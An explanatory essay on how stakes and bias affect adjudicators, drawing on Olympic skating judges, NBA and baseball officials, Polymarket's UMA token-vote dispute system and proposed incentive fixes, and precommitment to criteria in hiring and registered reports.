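At the 2026 Winter Olympics in Milan, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance final with 225.82 points to 224.39 for the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates (Associated Press, 2026). The French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, put the French couple nearly eight points ahead in the free dance, the second of the two segments. Newsday reports that the Americans would have won gold without her marks.

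Five of the nine judges favoured the Americans in the free dance, and three of the four who preferred the French did so by slim margins, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chock and Bates say their near perfect skate felt like a win* (2026). Under the majority rule the sport abandoned after 2002, those five votes would have won the Americans that segment. Averaging scores lets one judge with a strong preference outweigh several with mild ones.

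A large margin doesn't prove bias, and three other judges also put the French couple first. Liu and Shen warn against using their estimates as evidence against particular judges, partly because the figures are unstable for judges who have worked at few events. Because the marks were named, outsiders could calculate what one judge had contributed. Nobody could have done that with the anonymous marks of a decade earlier. The result still stood after more than 10,000 people signed a petition for an investigation. The ISU replied that a range of scores was normal and that it had "full confidence" in the scores. In October 2026, the Russian news site Lenta.ru reported that the ISU would discuss letting skaters contest judges' marks.

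### How much does dropping extreme marks help?

One mechanism the ISU uses to limit such differences is trimming, which removes the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest. Suppose four judges give a skater 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3. A fifth judge, who is from the skater's country, thinks the performance deserves 8.2 but may give more.

| Compatriot's mark | Average of all five | Average without the highest and lowest |
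| --- | --- | --- |
| 8.2 (honest) | 8.16 | 8.17 |
| 8.3 | 8.18 | 8.20 |
| 9.0 | 8.32 | 8.20 |

If the compatriot gives 9.0, the plain average rises by 0.16 and the trimmed average by only about 0.03. The trimmed average still rises because the inflated 9.0 is dropped instead of the 8.3, which then counts.

Trimming is much less useful against a small bias. Under trimming, a judge who gives 8.3 helps the skater as much as one who gives 9.0, and attracts far less attention. The smaller exaggeration even has a slightly larger effect with trimming than without it, because each remaining mark makes up a third of the average instead of a fifth. Liu and Shen similarly concluded that trimming removes only a small part of a typical compatriot bonus on real panels of nine.

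Trimming also fails when two judges cooperate. If the judge who would have given 8.1 trades votes with the compatriot and both give 9.0, trimming removes only one of the inflated marks. The average rises to 8.5 with or without trimming. A median, the most extreme form of trimming, would protect the result from any minority of the panel. But Zitzewitz notes that it rewards whoever can assemble a majority, as the five judges allegedly did in 2002.

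Trimming could also make judges mark more honestly. A judge who cares about looking competent may dislike seeing their mark crossed out, and so stay closer to the rest of the panel. But a judge who cares only about helping a compatriot should still give a very high mark, since it can't hurt and may help a little. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, tested which motive is stronger in freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow and judges score each run out of 100. Until 2018, five judges scored each run and all their marks counted. From the 2018/19 season, the sport used six or seven judges and dropped the highest and lowest marks, which it crossed out in the published results.

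The study covers 29,383 marks by 55 judges. Before the change, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges did. Afterwards the gap was 0.125, which Krumer and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Before the change, the compatriot judge gave the highest mark in 28.1 percent of men's runs, compared with the 20 percent expected from an unbiased judge. Afterwards the share fell to 19.4 percent, compared with an expected 16.7 percent.

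These results are encouraging, but the evidence that trimming caused them is weak. The fall of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.168, so it could be due to chance. A bias that was significant before the change and not significant afterwards has not necessarily shrunk. The bias also fell significantly in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105, but barely changed in women's finals, from 0.477 to 0.468.

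The sport also added a sixth judge at about the same time as it introduced trimming, but Krumer and colleagues calculated that this could account for at most a 20 percent reduction in compatriot bias, compared with the 66 percent they found. In the 2019/20 season or soon after, the sport also introduced an automatic alert when judges' marks were far apart, which could have discouraged extreme marks even without trimming. Snowboard halfpipe has always used trimming, so it could serve as a comparison. If compatriot bias fell there over the same years, trimming probably wasn't the reason for the reduction.

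Liu and Shen estimated how much panel selection still matters in skating by simulating thousands of redraws of the 2026 Olympic panels under the ISU's rules. Depending on their assumptions about honest disagreement, a different couple won the ice dance title in 45 to 57 percent of the redraws, and a different skater won the women's title in 20 to 27 percent. Some of this is unavoidable, since the result of any very close contest depends on who is judging. They propose a form of recusal in which judges from the leading skaters' countries are kept off the panel where possible. This should be easier than recusal in a small academic field, because judges from 59 federations appear in their data. It would remove the bonus for compatriots and the penalty on rivals, but it wouldn't stop a judge from doing a favour for an absent colleague.

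### When referees learn that someone is counting

Basketball provides a test of publicity, but the bias involved comes from shared race rather than from a stake in the outcome. A referee gains no money, promotion or victory when a player of the same race avoids a foul, so the evidence bears only indirectly on judges who profit from their rulings.

Price and Wolfers (2007), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, found that NBA players received more fouls from referees of the other race than from referees of their own. They attributed this to unconscious associations that influence split-second decisions. The study made the front page of The New York Times in May 2007, and star players and the league's commissioner commented on it.

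Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, then repeated the analysis on later seasons. They compared the number of fouls called on a player per 48 minutes (the length of a game) by crews entirely of the other race and by crews entirely of the player's own race.

| Seasons starting in | Extra fouls from a crew of the other race (standard error) |
| --- | --- |
| 1991–2002 (original study) | 0.182 (0.062) |
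| 2003–2006 (before the coverage) | 0.230 (0.093) |
| 2007–2010 (after the coverage) | −0.0002 (0.089) |

The first figure is about 4 percent of the average number of fouls. The second comes from games that the original study hadn't used, so the bias is unlikely to have been a statistical fluke. It also shows that the bias hadn't declined before the coverage. The pattern is similar in the unadjusted numbers. From 2003 to 2006, white players received 0.73 more fouls than black players when none of the three referees was white, and 0.44 more when all three were. After the coverage, the differences were 0.48 and 0.47, so the referees' race no longer mattered.

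Pope and colleagues checked whether the league had caused the change. Referees who left had been no more biased than those who stayed, and the newcomers were no less biased than their colleagues, so turnover was an unlikely cause. The bias was mostly confined to crews of a single race, so the league could also have reduced it by assigning more mixed crews. The proportion of mixed crews rose in the seasons starting in 2006 and 2007 but then declined slightly, which suggested to them that it was not the cause. League officials also said they had not discussed the study with referees or changed the referees' training or incentives. Pope and colleagues concluded that the referees had probably corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

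That is plausible, but the referees also learned that economists were counting their calls and that newspapers would print the results. They may have changed because they wanted to be fair, because they feared embarrassment, or both. To separate the two motives, the league would have had to tell some referees about the bias privately. In the motorcycle lawsuit experiments, students who were privately warned about self-serving bias stayed as biased as before, which is some reason to think publicity mattered for the referees. However, unlike the referees, those students had a side to argue for.

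In July 2007, news also broke that federal investigators were looking into Tim Donaghy, a referee who had bet on games, including his own. The scandal may explain the drop, since it gave every referee a reason to expect closer scrutiny of odd calls, whatever they thought about race. The drop could also be due to chance, as it is significant only at the 10 percent level. There was no similar league without the publicity to compare with.

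In baseball, the comparison is between ballparks instead of years. Home-plate umpires decide whether a pitch that the batter lets pass was a strike, and in the early 2000s the league used cameras in some ballparks to grade these decisions. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) found that umpires called more strikes for pitchers of their own race or ethnicity, mainly where scrutiny was low. The bias appeared in parks without the cameras but not in parks with them. Because umpires travel between parks, the comparison isn't between two separate groups of umpires. As in basketball, the officials had an affinity with some players but no stake in the result.

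Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2015) later re-examined the question and found that the evidence of racial bias depended heavily on the choice of data and statistical model. If there was no bias to begin with, the cameras can't have removed it. The baseball study's design is promising, but its result is disputed, so it is weaker evidence that camera monitoring cures bias than its frequent citation suggests.

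Cameras record where the ball went, so a league can check whether an umpire's call was correct, and replay and challenge systems can use similar records to overturn individual calls. Skating's reviewers lack this kind of check and can only compare a judge's marks with other marks.

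## Can penalties and payments keep voters honest when they have bet on the outcome?

Sports leagues ban referees from betting on the games they referee. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, lets people vote on a disputed question even if they have bet on the answer. It relies on a financial penalty to keep them honest.

### How a disputed bet gets settled

Traders on Polymarket buy Yes or No shares in questions such as whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. A share in the winning answer pays $1 and the other pays nothing, so somebody has to declare which answer won. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750. Other people then have two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A proposer whose answer is wrong or too early loses the bond. The first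 dispute restarts the process with a new proposal, and a second sends the question to a vote.

The voters own a cryptocurrency called UMA, which shares its name with the project that runs the voting. They debate the evidence for a day or two on Discord, a chat platform, before voting. To vote, they must deposit tokens, and each deposited token counts as one vote. UMA sets no minimum deposit. Voters submit encrypted votes over 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24, so that nobody can copy the others.

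UMA's *DVM 2.0* describes the company's voting system as it launched in 2023. An answer wins only if holders of at least 5 million tokens vote and holders of 65 percent of all deposited tokens agree on it. Otherwise the question goes to another round. Anyone who votes for a losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1 percent of their deposit, a penalty known as slashing, and the voters on the winning side share the money. UMA chose the 0.1 percent rate so that someone who always voted wrongly would lose about as much in penalties as they earned in ordinary interest on their deposit.

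### Settling bets without token holders

Kalshi, a rival exchange registered with the US derivatives regulator, settles all its markets itself. It told Barron's that it tries to prevent disputes by wording its contracts carefully. Settling markets in-house removes voters with bets, as long as the staff who decide don't trade, but the company still has a reputation to protect and customers it would rather not anger. Polymarket had a legal reason to use UMA instead, because moving to it in 2022 strengthened the argument that Polymarket was a decentralised offshore platform outside the regulator's reach, according to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA.

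Banks use another arrangement for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a company or government fails to pay its debts. Since 2009, regional committees of banks and investment firms have decided whether such a failure has happened. The members trade these contracts themselves, so a bank may gain or lose from its own vote. Each committee originally had ten votes for dealer banks and five for investors, and an answer needed twelve of the fifteen, so the banks couldn't decide a question alone. If no answer got twelve votes, the question went to outside reviewers.

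The committees publish how each member voted, but outsiders usually can't see what contracts the member holds. For UMA, a public blockchain records both the votes and the bets, but the people behind them are anonymous.

### Voters with bets

In May 2026, two newspapers used these public records to look for voters who had bet on the questions they were deciding. Chepkova reports that The Wall Street Journal found at least one such voter in about a fifth of disputes, and linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets (cryptocurrency accounts, of which one person can have several) held more than half the voting power. Bloomberg found even greater concentration, with nine wallets casting about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket disputes, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy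 BTC Market*.

For the Barron's article *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, Devor (2026) randomly sampled 50 disputes from a four-month period. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the question, and all of these voters voted for the answer they had bet on.

A sample of 50 would almost never contain 36 such disputes if the true rate were one in five, so the newspapers must have covered different periods or used different methods to match voters with bets. Both newspapers probably missed some conflicts, because a voter can bet from an account with no visible link to the wallet that holds their tokens.

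Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21 percent of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous year, but those markets can be very large. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reports that 230 contracts went through the process in April 2026, with more than $1 billion in combined trading. In June, a disagreement over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" peace held up a $345 million market on Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

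The perfect match between votes and bets is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest voters would produce much the same pattern. Someone who thinks Trump and Xi didn't speak will buy No shares and, if the question goes to a vote, vote No for the same reason.

Devor found no one who voted against their own bet, though an honest voter might be expected to do so occasionally after learning something during the debate. However, trading continues throughout the debate and the vote, so bettors who change their minds can sell before voting and no longer count as voters with an active bet. Others may decide how to vote and then buy shares. In that case the bet didn't influence the vote, but a large token holder who does this is profiting from advance knowledge of their own ruling.

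An experiment could separate belief from self-interest by giving people shares at random before they read the evidence on a disputed question. Without that experiment, we can't rule out that even sincere votes are biased, because a Polymarket voter who buys shares early and then follows the news for a month is in a similar position to the students who knew their side before they read the motorcycle lawsuit.

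UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes were too few to change any result. Even so, those voters could still have been biased, and counting their votes leaves out any influence they had on other voters. In the Trump–Xi dispute, a voter with roughly 10 percent of the vote announced on Discord that they would vote Yes. The market's odds of Yes climbed to 96.5 percent, although there were no new reports of a conversation.

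### Do voters without bets know less?

A prominent voter known as "Scout" admitted to regularly voting on questions he had bet on. He defended the practice by arguing that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest is "morons with no conflict of interest". He means that people with money on a question have studied it, while others have no reason to. Editors who know an author's work make a similar argument for handling that author's papers.

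Scout is right about small voters. Someone with a $1,000 deposit loses $1 for a wrong vote, but twenty minutes of research takes about $4 worth of time, even at $12 an hour. Such a voter would do better to skip the research and follow the crowd.

But large voters have a reason to do the research even if they haven't bet. The ten largest together held roughly 6.5 million tokens in mid-2025, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. At the May 2026 price of 51 cents, their holdings average about $330,000 each, so a wrong vote would cost the average holder in this group about $330. Avoiding that loss is easily worth an hour's reading, and these voters decide most disputes.

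Many disputes also take little expertise to resolve. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified 3,323 past UMA votes and found that 54 percent ended in "too early", meaning somebody had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. A voter can often check this by reading the deadline and a few news reports.

Scout's defence also assumes that bettors use what they know to reach the right answer. A bettor who has studied a question for weeks knows the best arguments for both sides, but has a reason to present only one side's on Discord. To test the defence, a researcher could take old disputes in which the facts later became clear and compare how often voters with and without bets were right. If the bettors were right more often even when the right answer made their bets lose, Scout would have a good case. A researcher can't run this test on Devor's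 sample, because none of the voters in it voted against their bets.

### When lying pays

Manipulating a vote is profitable if the gain from a false result exceeds the penalty. Suppose a voter has deposited $1 million in tokens and owns 20,000 Yes shares. The true answer is No, so the shares are nearly worthless, but they would pay $20,000 if Yes won. Voting Yes and losing costs 0.1 percent of the deposit, or $1,000. If that vote changes the result to Yes, the voter gains $20,000 and pays no penalty, because only the losing side pays one. Lying is therefore profitable on average if its chance of changing the result is more than about 1 in 21.

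For this reason, the main deterrent in UMA's design is the token's price, not the 0.1 percent penalty. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* says the design assumes that if someone bought or bribed a majority and forced through a false answer, nobody would trust the system again and the token would become worthless. When the system launched, voters also had to wait seven days to withdraw their deposits, so attackers couldn't sell before the price fell. UMA concedes that the assumption is "probably not entirely true", because attackers could likely still sell their tokens for something.

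Whether an attack would be profitable depends heavily on how far a corrupt vote would lower the token's price. UMA reported that about 20 million tokens took part in a typical vote before 2023. If the same number are on deposit today, they are worth about $10.2 million at the May 2026 price, and an attacker who wanted 65 percent of them would need about $6.6 million worth. To profit, the attacker would have to gain more than $6.6 million from the false result if the vote made the token worthless, but only more than $2 million if the price fell by 30 percent.

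How much an attacker can gain is often exaggerated. A false result can't redirect more money than the open interest, which is the value of the bets still open when the vote begins. That makes open interest a better measure than trading volume, which counts a share again each time it changes hands. The Defiant uses trading volume when it compares the $95 million total value of UMA tokens in mid-2025 with $242 million of trading on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit.

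### Why the penalty rewards agreement

UMA's software has no independent record of the truth, so it treats the winning answer as correct and penalises everyone who didn't vote for it. Suppose a voter is 90 percent sure that the answer is No, but thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Yes will win. If the penalty on their $1 million deposit is $1,000, the expected penalty is $700 for voting No and $300 for voting Yes, so a voter who cares only about the penalty will vote Yes.

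In theory, this rarely happens. People who must choose the same answer without talking to each other look for one that stands out, which game theorists call a Schelling point. UMA expects the truth to stand out, and encrypts votes to stop people from coordinating on anything else. This probably works well for the winner of a football match, but it works less well if a large token holder can announce a vote on Discord and everyone else has to decide whether to join the likely majority.

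The system failed in March 2025 on a Polymarket question about whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. The question had drawn about $7 million in trading. Liu and colleagues report that no qualifying agreement existed when someone proposed the answer Yes. Other people challenged it, as the system intends, and the question went to the token holders, who made Yes final. According to a news headline that Liu and colleagues cite, Polymarket called this an "unprecedented" attack by a large UMA holder.

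Public evidence showed that there was no agreement, so research was not the problem. Some Yes voters may have had nothing to gain from the bets and voted that way because they expected Yes to win. UMA's rules penalized voters who correctly rejected Yes and divided the proceeds among those who accepted it. The token was still worth $95 million in total a few months later, which also counts against the idea that a corrupt vote destroys the token's value.

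### Paying people with bets to tell the truth

Nearly a decade earlier, Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock calculated how much it would cost to make honesty the best choice for voters who have bet on the outcome, whom they call arbiters (*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, 2016).

One design first reduces how much an arbiter can gain by changing a vote. Each Yes share pays out according to the fraction of arbiters who answer Yes, so if 90 out of 100 say Yes, it pays 90 cents. An arbiter with 1,000 Yes shares then gains only $10 by switching from No to Yes. In an ordinary market, the same switch could be worth $1,000 if it decided the result.

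Each arbiter is also paid for giving the same answer as one other arbiter, chosen at random. A match on the less expected answer pays more. To see why, suppose most arbiters will probably say Yes. An arbiter who finds from the evidence that the answer is No may still expect 65 percent of the others to say Yes, perhaps because they use different news sources. An arbiter who finds that the answer is Yes expects 95 percent to say Yes. If every match paid the same, both would say Yes, even though one of them found that the answer is No.

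Freeman and colleagues fix this by basing the payments on the midpoint of the two expectations, which is 80 percent here. Two matching No answers pay 0.8 × k and two matching Yes answers pay 0.2 × k, where the organiser chooses k. Answers that don't match pay nothing. The gap between the two expectations, δ, is 0.3 in this example. It is close to 1 for a question like who won a basketball championship, because anyone who looks up the answer expects everyone else to find the same one. It is lower for a question like whether a politician lied in a debate.

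If the other arbiters are honest, an arbiter with n shares does best by being honest too whenever

k ≥ 2n / (m × δ)

where m is the number of arbiters. With 1,000 shares, 100 arbiters and a δ of 0.3, k must be at least $66.67. The table shows the choice facing an arbiter who holds 1,000 Yes shares and has found that the answer is No.

| | Say No (honest) | Say Yes (dishonest) |
| --- | --- | --- |
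| Chance that the other arbiter gives the same answer | 35% | 65% |
| Payment if the answers match | $53.33 | $13.33 |
| Average payment | $18.67 | $8.67 |
| Extra value of the arbiter's shares | $0 | $10.00 |
| Total | $18.67 | $18.67 |

At this k, the two choices are equally good, and any larger k makes honesty the better one. On a clearer question, with a δ of 0.9, a k of about $22 would be enough.

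Trading fees pay for all this. A fee also limits how many cheap shares one person can buy. With a 5 percent fee, nobody has a reason to sell a share for less than about 4.8 cents, so $1,000 buys at most 21,000 shares. Let f be the fee, M the total that traders put at risk and B the most that any one arbiter can spend. The fees cover the payments if

f × M ≥ 2B(1 + f) / (f × δ)

The fee must be about 4.6 percent for a perfectly clear question on which no arbiter can spend more than 0.1 percent of the total. It rises to about 8.5 percent when δ is 0.3. These figures assume the worst case, in which an arbiter keeps returning to the market to buy at the lowest possible price. If each person can trade only once, a fee below 5 percent is enough for a clear question, even when one arbiter supplies 2 percent of the money.

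The number of arbiters doesn't appear in the second formula. Adding arbiters makes each vote less influential but spreads the same fees over more people, and these effects cancel out.

UMA doesn't meet the conditions for these results. Freeman and colleagues assume that the arbiters are distinct people whose identities the organiser can check, with one vote each and a limited budget. They also suggest choosing the arbiters after trading has ended, so that nobody can buy shares knowing that they will help decide the question. UMA's voters are anonymous, have one vote per token, and can trade until the result is final. The formulas also cover only an arbiter's own shares. A bribe from another trader would add to the gain from lying, so k would have to be larger.

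Even if the conditions hold, honesty is the best choice only for an arbiter who expects the others to be honest. If all the arbiters in the example agreed to say No whatever the evidence, each would collect $53.33 every time, far more than honest arbiters earn on average. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to later methods that compare each person's answers across several questions. Their results are proofs and calculations, which don't show how real arbiters would behave.

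### Adding a reviewer above the voters

Liu and colleagues address the same weakness by adding someone who can overrule the majority. The process starts like UMA's, with a bonded proposal and a challenge. Before the vote, software uses open interest to estimate the most anyone could gain from a false result. Voters then choose how much of their deposit to put at risk on that question, and the vote goes ahead only if the total is large enough.

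The result takes effect at once, so winners can collect their money, but the voters' deposits stay locked for a review period. During that time anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the majority voted for an objectively false answer, the original payout stands, but those voters lose everything they put at risk, and that money goes to the traders they harmed as compensation.

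The total that voters must put at risk is r = π / α, where π is the largest possible gain from a false result and α is the share of the votes needed to control the outcome. If the largest possible gain is $650,000 and control takes 65 percent of the votes, r is $1 million. Attackers then need at least $650,000 of deposits behind the false answer. They would lose all of it and so couldn't profit, whereas under UMA's penalty they would lose nothing.

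The test isn't enough when one deposit backs several questions at once. Suppose one voter's $1 million is the only backing for two markets of this kind. Each market passes the test separately, but the voter gains $1.3 million by corrupting both and can lose only $1 million. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second condition. Each voter is responsible for a share of every market's required deposit, in proportion to their share of the votes there, and the total can't exceed what they own. In this example the total is $2 million, so one of the markets has to wait.

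Together, the two conditions imply that no attack is profitable. If a group corrupts one or more markets, the gain from each can be divided among the members in proportion to the deposits they used there. By the first condition, the deposits used in each market are worth at least as much as the gain, so no member's share exceeds what they put behind the false answers. By the second, no member's share exceeds their entire deposit. The reviewer takes the smaller of those two amounts, so every member loses at least as much as they gain.

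The proof assumes that someone appeals against every corrupt result and that the reviewer always rules correctly. The reviewer might be the platform itself. The most serious cases would then go to an in-house adjudicator, as at Kalshi, and that adjudicator would have its own stake in avoiding embarrassment. But a reviewer who hears only appeals handles far fewer questions, so a platform could hire outsiders without bets to decide the appeals. The proof also covers only people who want money, and someone who wanted a false result for political reasons might accept the loss.

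Liu and colleagues also worked out what it would cost to bring in enough voters. Each market would offer a fixed reward, which voters would share in proportion to the deposits they put at risk. They estimated the size of the reward from 3,029 Polymarket questions challenged before June 2026, using the open interest and UMA deposits at the time. They simulated each question 1,000 times at each of three average research costs.

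| Average cost of research per voter | What it represents | Reward that is enough for 99% of markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.20 | A quick check with AI help | About $20 |
| $1 | About 5 minutes of a person's time | About $120 |
| $4 | About 20 minutes of a person's time | About $480 |

A single lost $750 bond would cover any of these rewards, so a platform could apparently afford to pay for research by people who haven't bet. This weakens Scout's claim that there is "not really a good middle ground". However, the model assumes that every participating voter does the research and learns the right answer, but a voter could collect the reward by copying the most confident person on Discord. The rewards are also low because one or a few large voters are often enough to back a market. Their deposits would deter fraud, but the result would depend on very few people reading the evidence correctly.

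The simulation left out 24 markets because all the UMA deposits together were too small to secure them. These markets are less than 1 percent of the total, but they have the most money at stake relative to the deposits, which makes them the most attractive to an attacker. Liu and colleagues suggest sending such cases straight to the reviewer. The main simulation also treats each market separately, although the same deposits may have to cover many disputes in a busy week.

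The design applies only to questions with one correct answer, because a reviewer can't fairly take someone's deposit for choosing one reasonable reading over another. It would have covered the mineral deal, but many of the largest recent disputes have been about what the market's rules meant.

### What Polymarket and UMA have changed

By late November 2026, Polymarket had not adopted a formal second tier. Its published procedure still ended in a UMA vote after two disputes and did not require voters to disclose a bet or abstain. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, had called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements were coming. UMA.rocks, a UMA community group, had removed Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Polymarket also faced a lawsuit alleging that its settlement process could be manipulated (Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

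Polymarket uses software instead of voters to settle bets on whether a cryptocurrency's price will rise or fall over a set period. The software compares the average price at the start with the average at the end. Traders could still try to move the price near the deadline, though an average is harder to move than a single price. The method can't settle bets about wars, deals or phone calls.

For those questions, Polymarket sometimes acts as an informal reviewer. In 2024, UMA's voters ruled on whether Barron Trump had helped create a cryptocurrency called DJT, and Polymarket announced that they had got it wrong (The Block's *Polymarket contradicts UMA’s resolution on Barron Trump's involvement with DJT token*). It then refunded traders. In the Trump–Xi dispute, Trump had told reporters that he had spoken to Xi, but Chinese state media never confirmed a March call. Polymarket stepped in earlier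 this time, publicly clarifying that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken. Dozens of UMA voters then switched sides, and No won. They may have found Polymarket's reasoning convincing, but anyone who wanted only to avoid the penalty would also have switched, because the clarification made it obvious which side would win.

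## Does fixing the rules in advance restrain an interested judge?

Many of Polymarket's largest disputes are about what a market's rules mean, and a voter who has bet on the market can choose the meaning that wins the bet. Other adjudicators have the same opportunity whenever they can choose between defensible criteria. Suppose an official must award a contract to build a bridge. One bidder is cheaper, the other has built more bridges, and the official's brother works for the cheaper one. The official can give good reasons for deciding that price matters most, but could give equally good reasons for favoring experience if the brother worked for the other firm. Nobody can expose this bias by checking the facts, because the official hasn't misstated any. The official may also sincerely believe the reasons.

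Precommitment takes this choice away. If the official must announce the scoring weights before the bids arrive, such as 40 percent for price and 60 percent for experience, the brother's job can't influence them. Precommitment fails if the official already knows who will bid and what their strengths are.

### Redefining merit

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on hiring and college admissions. Participants let race or gender influence their choices, then justified them by exaggerating the importance of the qualifications their preferred candidate had. This made them look unbiased to others and to themselves.

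Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, tested whether committing to criteria in advance reduces discrimination. They asked people to assess applicants for jobs such as police chief, and varied whether an applicant with the same qualifications was a man or a woman. The evaluators changed their view of what a police chief needs, giving more weight to the strengths the man happened to have, though they didn't see him as tougher or better at communicating than the woman. Those who shifted their criteria this way also thought of themselves as more objective. In another experiment, requiring evaluators to commit to their criteria before they learned the applicant's gender eliminated the discrimination.

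The samples were small, and a larger replication published in 2020 found the opposite bias. Male evaluators favoured the woman for police chief, especially if the researchers had first made them feel objective. Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that suited her, so criteria still seemed to follow preferences. The replication repeated the basic hiring experiment but not the one on commitment, so the finding that matters most here still rests on the original small study. Blair-Loy, Mayorova and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence on hiring and knew of no other study in which agreeing on criteria in advance reduced bias.

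Research on how people judge scientific evidence offers some independent support. In the last experiment of *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019), participants read about studies that compared day care with home care, used different methods and reached different conclusions. Participants who saw the results first tended to reject the method behind any result they disagreed with. Others had to say which method was more valid before they saw the results. Their prior beliefs had no detectable influence on how they rated the evidence, and they changed their minds more.

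However, a prior belief is different from a stake. Some participants thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to, so they had a reason to hope that the studies would favour day care. A later analysis of Ebersole's data found that these participants followed their beliefs rather than their hopes. The commitment therefore had no wishful thinking to remove, so the experiment couldn't show whether commitment restrains self-interest.

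### Judging the evidence before learning the stake

In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) had participants advise a client on which of two products to choose, and gave them a small but real financial stake in the recommendation. Each product was an urn of five balls, and the client would receive the value of one ball drawn at random. Product A had three $2 balls and two worth nothing. Product B was equally likely to have four $2 balls or two, with the rest worth nothing. The adviser saw one ball drawn from B, and earned a 15-cent commission for recommending the product the researchers had selected.

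One ball is enough to show which product is worth more on average. If the ball is worth $2, the chance that B is the good version rises from one-half to two-thirds, and B's average value becomes $1.33, compared with $1.20 for A. If the ball is worth nothing, B's average value falls to $1. An honest adviser would therefore recommend B after a $2 ball and A after a worthless one, whatever the commission.

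All the advisers saw the ball and learned about the commission before they made a recommendation, but the order varied. When the ball and the commission pointed to different products, advisers who saw the ball first were more likely to give the honest recommendation. When both pointed to the same product, the order made no difference. This fits the motorcycle lawsuit experiments, in which students who learned their side only after reading the file were less biased. In further tests, multiplying the payments by 10 or 100 didn't significantly change the effect of the order, though these tests had only 275 and 110 participants.

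When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia let advisers choose whether to see the ball or the commission first, 55 percent of those who said they worked in finance, insurance or law asked to see the ball first, compared with 45 percent of a general online sample. The researchers then charged some of the online participants 5 cents for one order or the other. Thirty percent were willing to pay to see the ball first, and 41 percent to see the commission first.

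The advisers who chose to see the ball before the commission tended to behave more honestly in a separate task, so a voluntary commitment would mostly attract the people who need it least. A compulsory commitment can work even on people who wouldn't choose it, since advisers who wanted to see the commission first gave fewer self-serving recommendations when the researchers made them see the ball first.

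A judge who commits to a provisional verdict may defend it against better evidence. In an experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, whose abstract is reprinted in *In error* (Lewis, 2017), people who wrote down an initial estimate paid less attention to later information and ended up less accurate. Committing to criteria instead avoids much of this problem, because the verdict can still change as the evidence comes in.

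### Bias in applying fixed criteria

A judge with fixed criteria still has to decide how well each candidate meets them. Blair-Loy and colleagues studied an American engineering department that agreed on six criteria for hiring professors, including research productivity and teaching ability. Over four years, the faculty used them to score 62 shortlisted candidates from 0 to 4.

Women received lower scores for research productivity than men with the same number of published articles and years since their doctorate. The gap averaged 0.36 points, and 0.29 points when the researchers instead compared candidates with the same h-index, which combines the number of a researcher's papers with how often others cite them. The faculty had agreed that productivity mattered, but they still had to decide whether each record was "good" or "excellent".

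Three of the nine professors the department hired while using the criteria were women, compared with one in nine over the previous eight years. These numbers are too small to show that the criteria caused the change. The department also began its hiring meetings with an anonymous summary of everyone's scores, so that the first person to speak, often a senior man, had less influence.

Blair-Loy and colleagues recommend including at least one criterion that can be compared with an independent count. They found the gap in this department by making such a comparison. The bridge official could skew a score for "experience" more easily than a count of completed bridges.

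*Designing Gender Equity* (Mocanu, 2024) is a larger study of public sector hiring in Brazil after a reform reduced employers' discretion. Limiting discretion within existing selection methods, or adding impartial ones, cut the gender gap in hiring by a third. Abolishing subjective methods such as interviews did not help. Like the other hiring studies, this one measured bias against a group, not the effect of a personal stake.

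### Accepting a study before its results exist

Scientists usually have a stake in their own results, because journals prefer studies that support the hypothesis being tested. A researcher who finds nothing can try another analysis or leave the study unpublished, and an editor can reject a dull result by finding fault with the method. Registered reports restrict all three practices. Researchers submit their hypothesis and methods before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

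In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

Authors choose the format, so the format may not explain the whole difference. A guarantee of publication is more useful to a researcher who has a risky hypothesis or is repeating a doubtful experiment than to one who expects a clear positive result. Registered reports may therefore test more false hypotheses.

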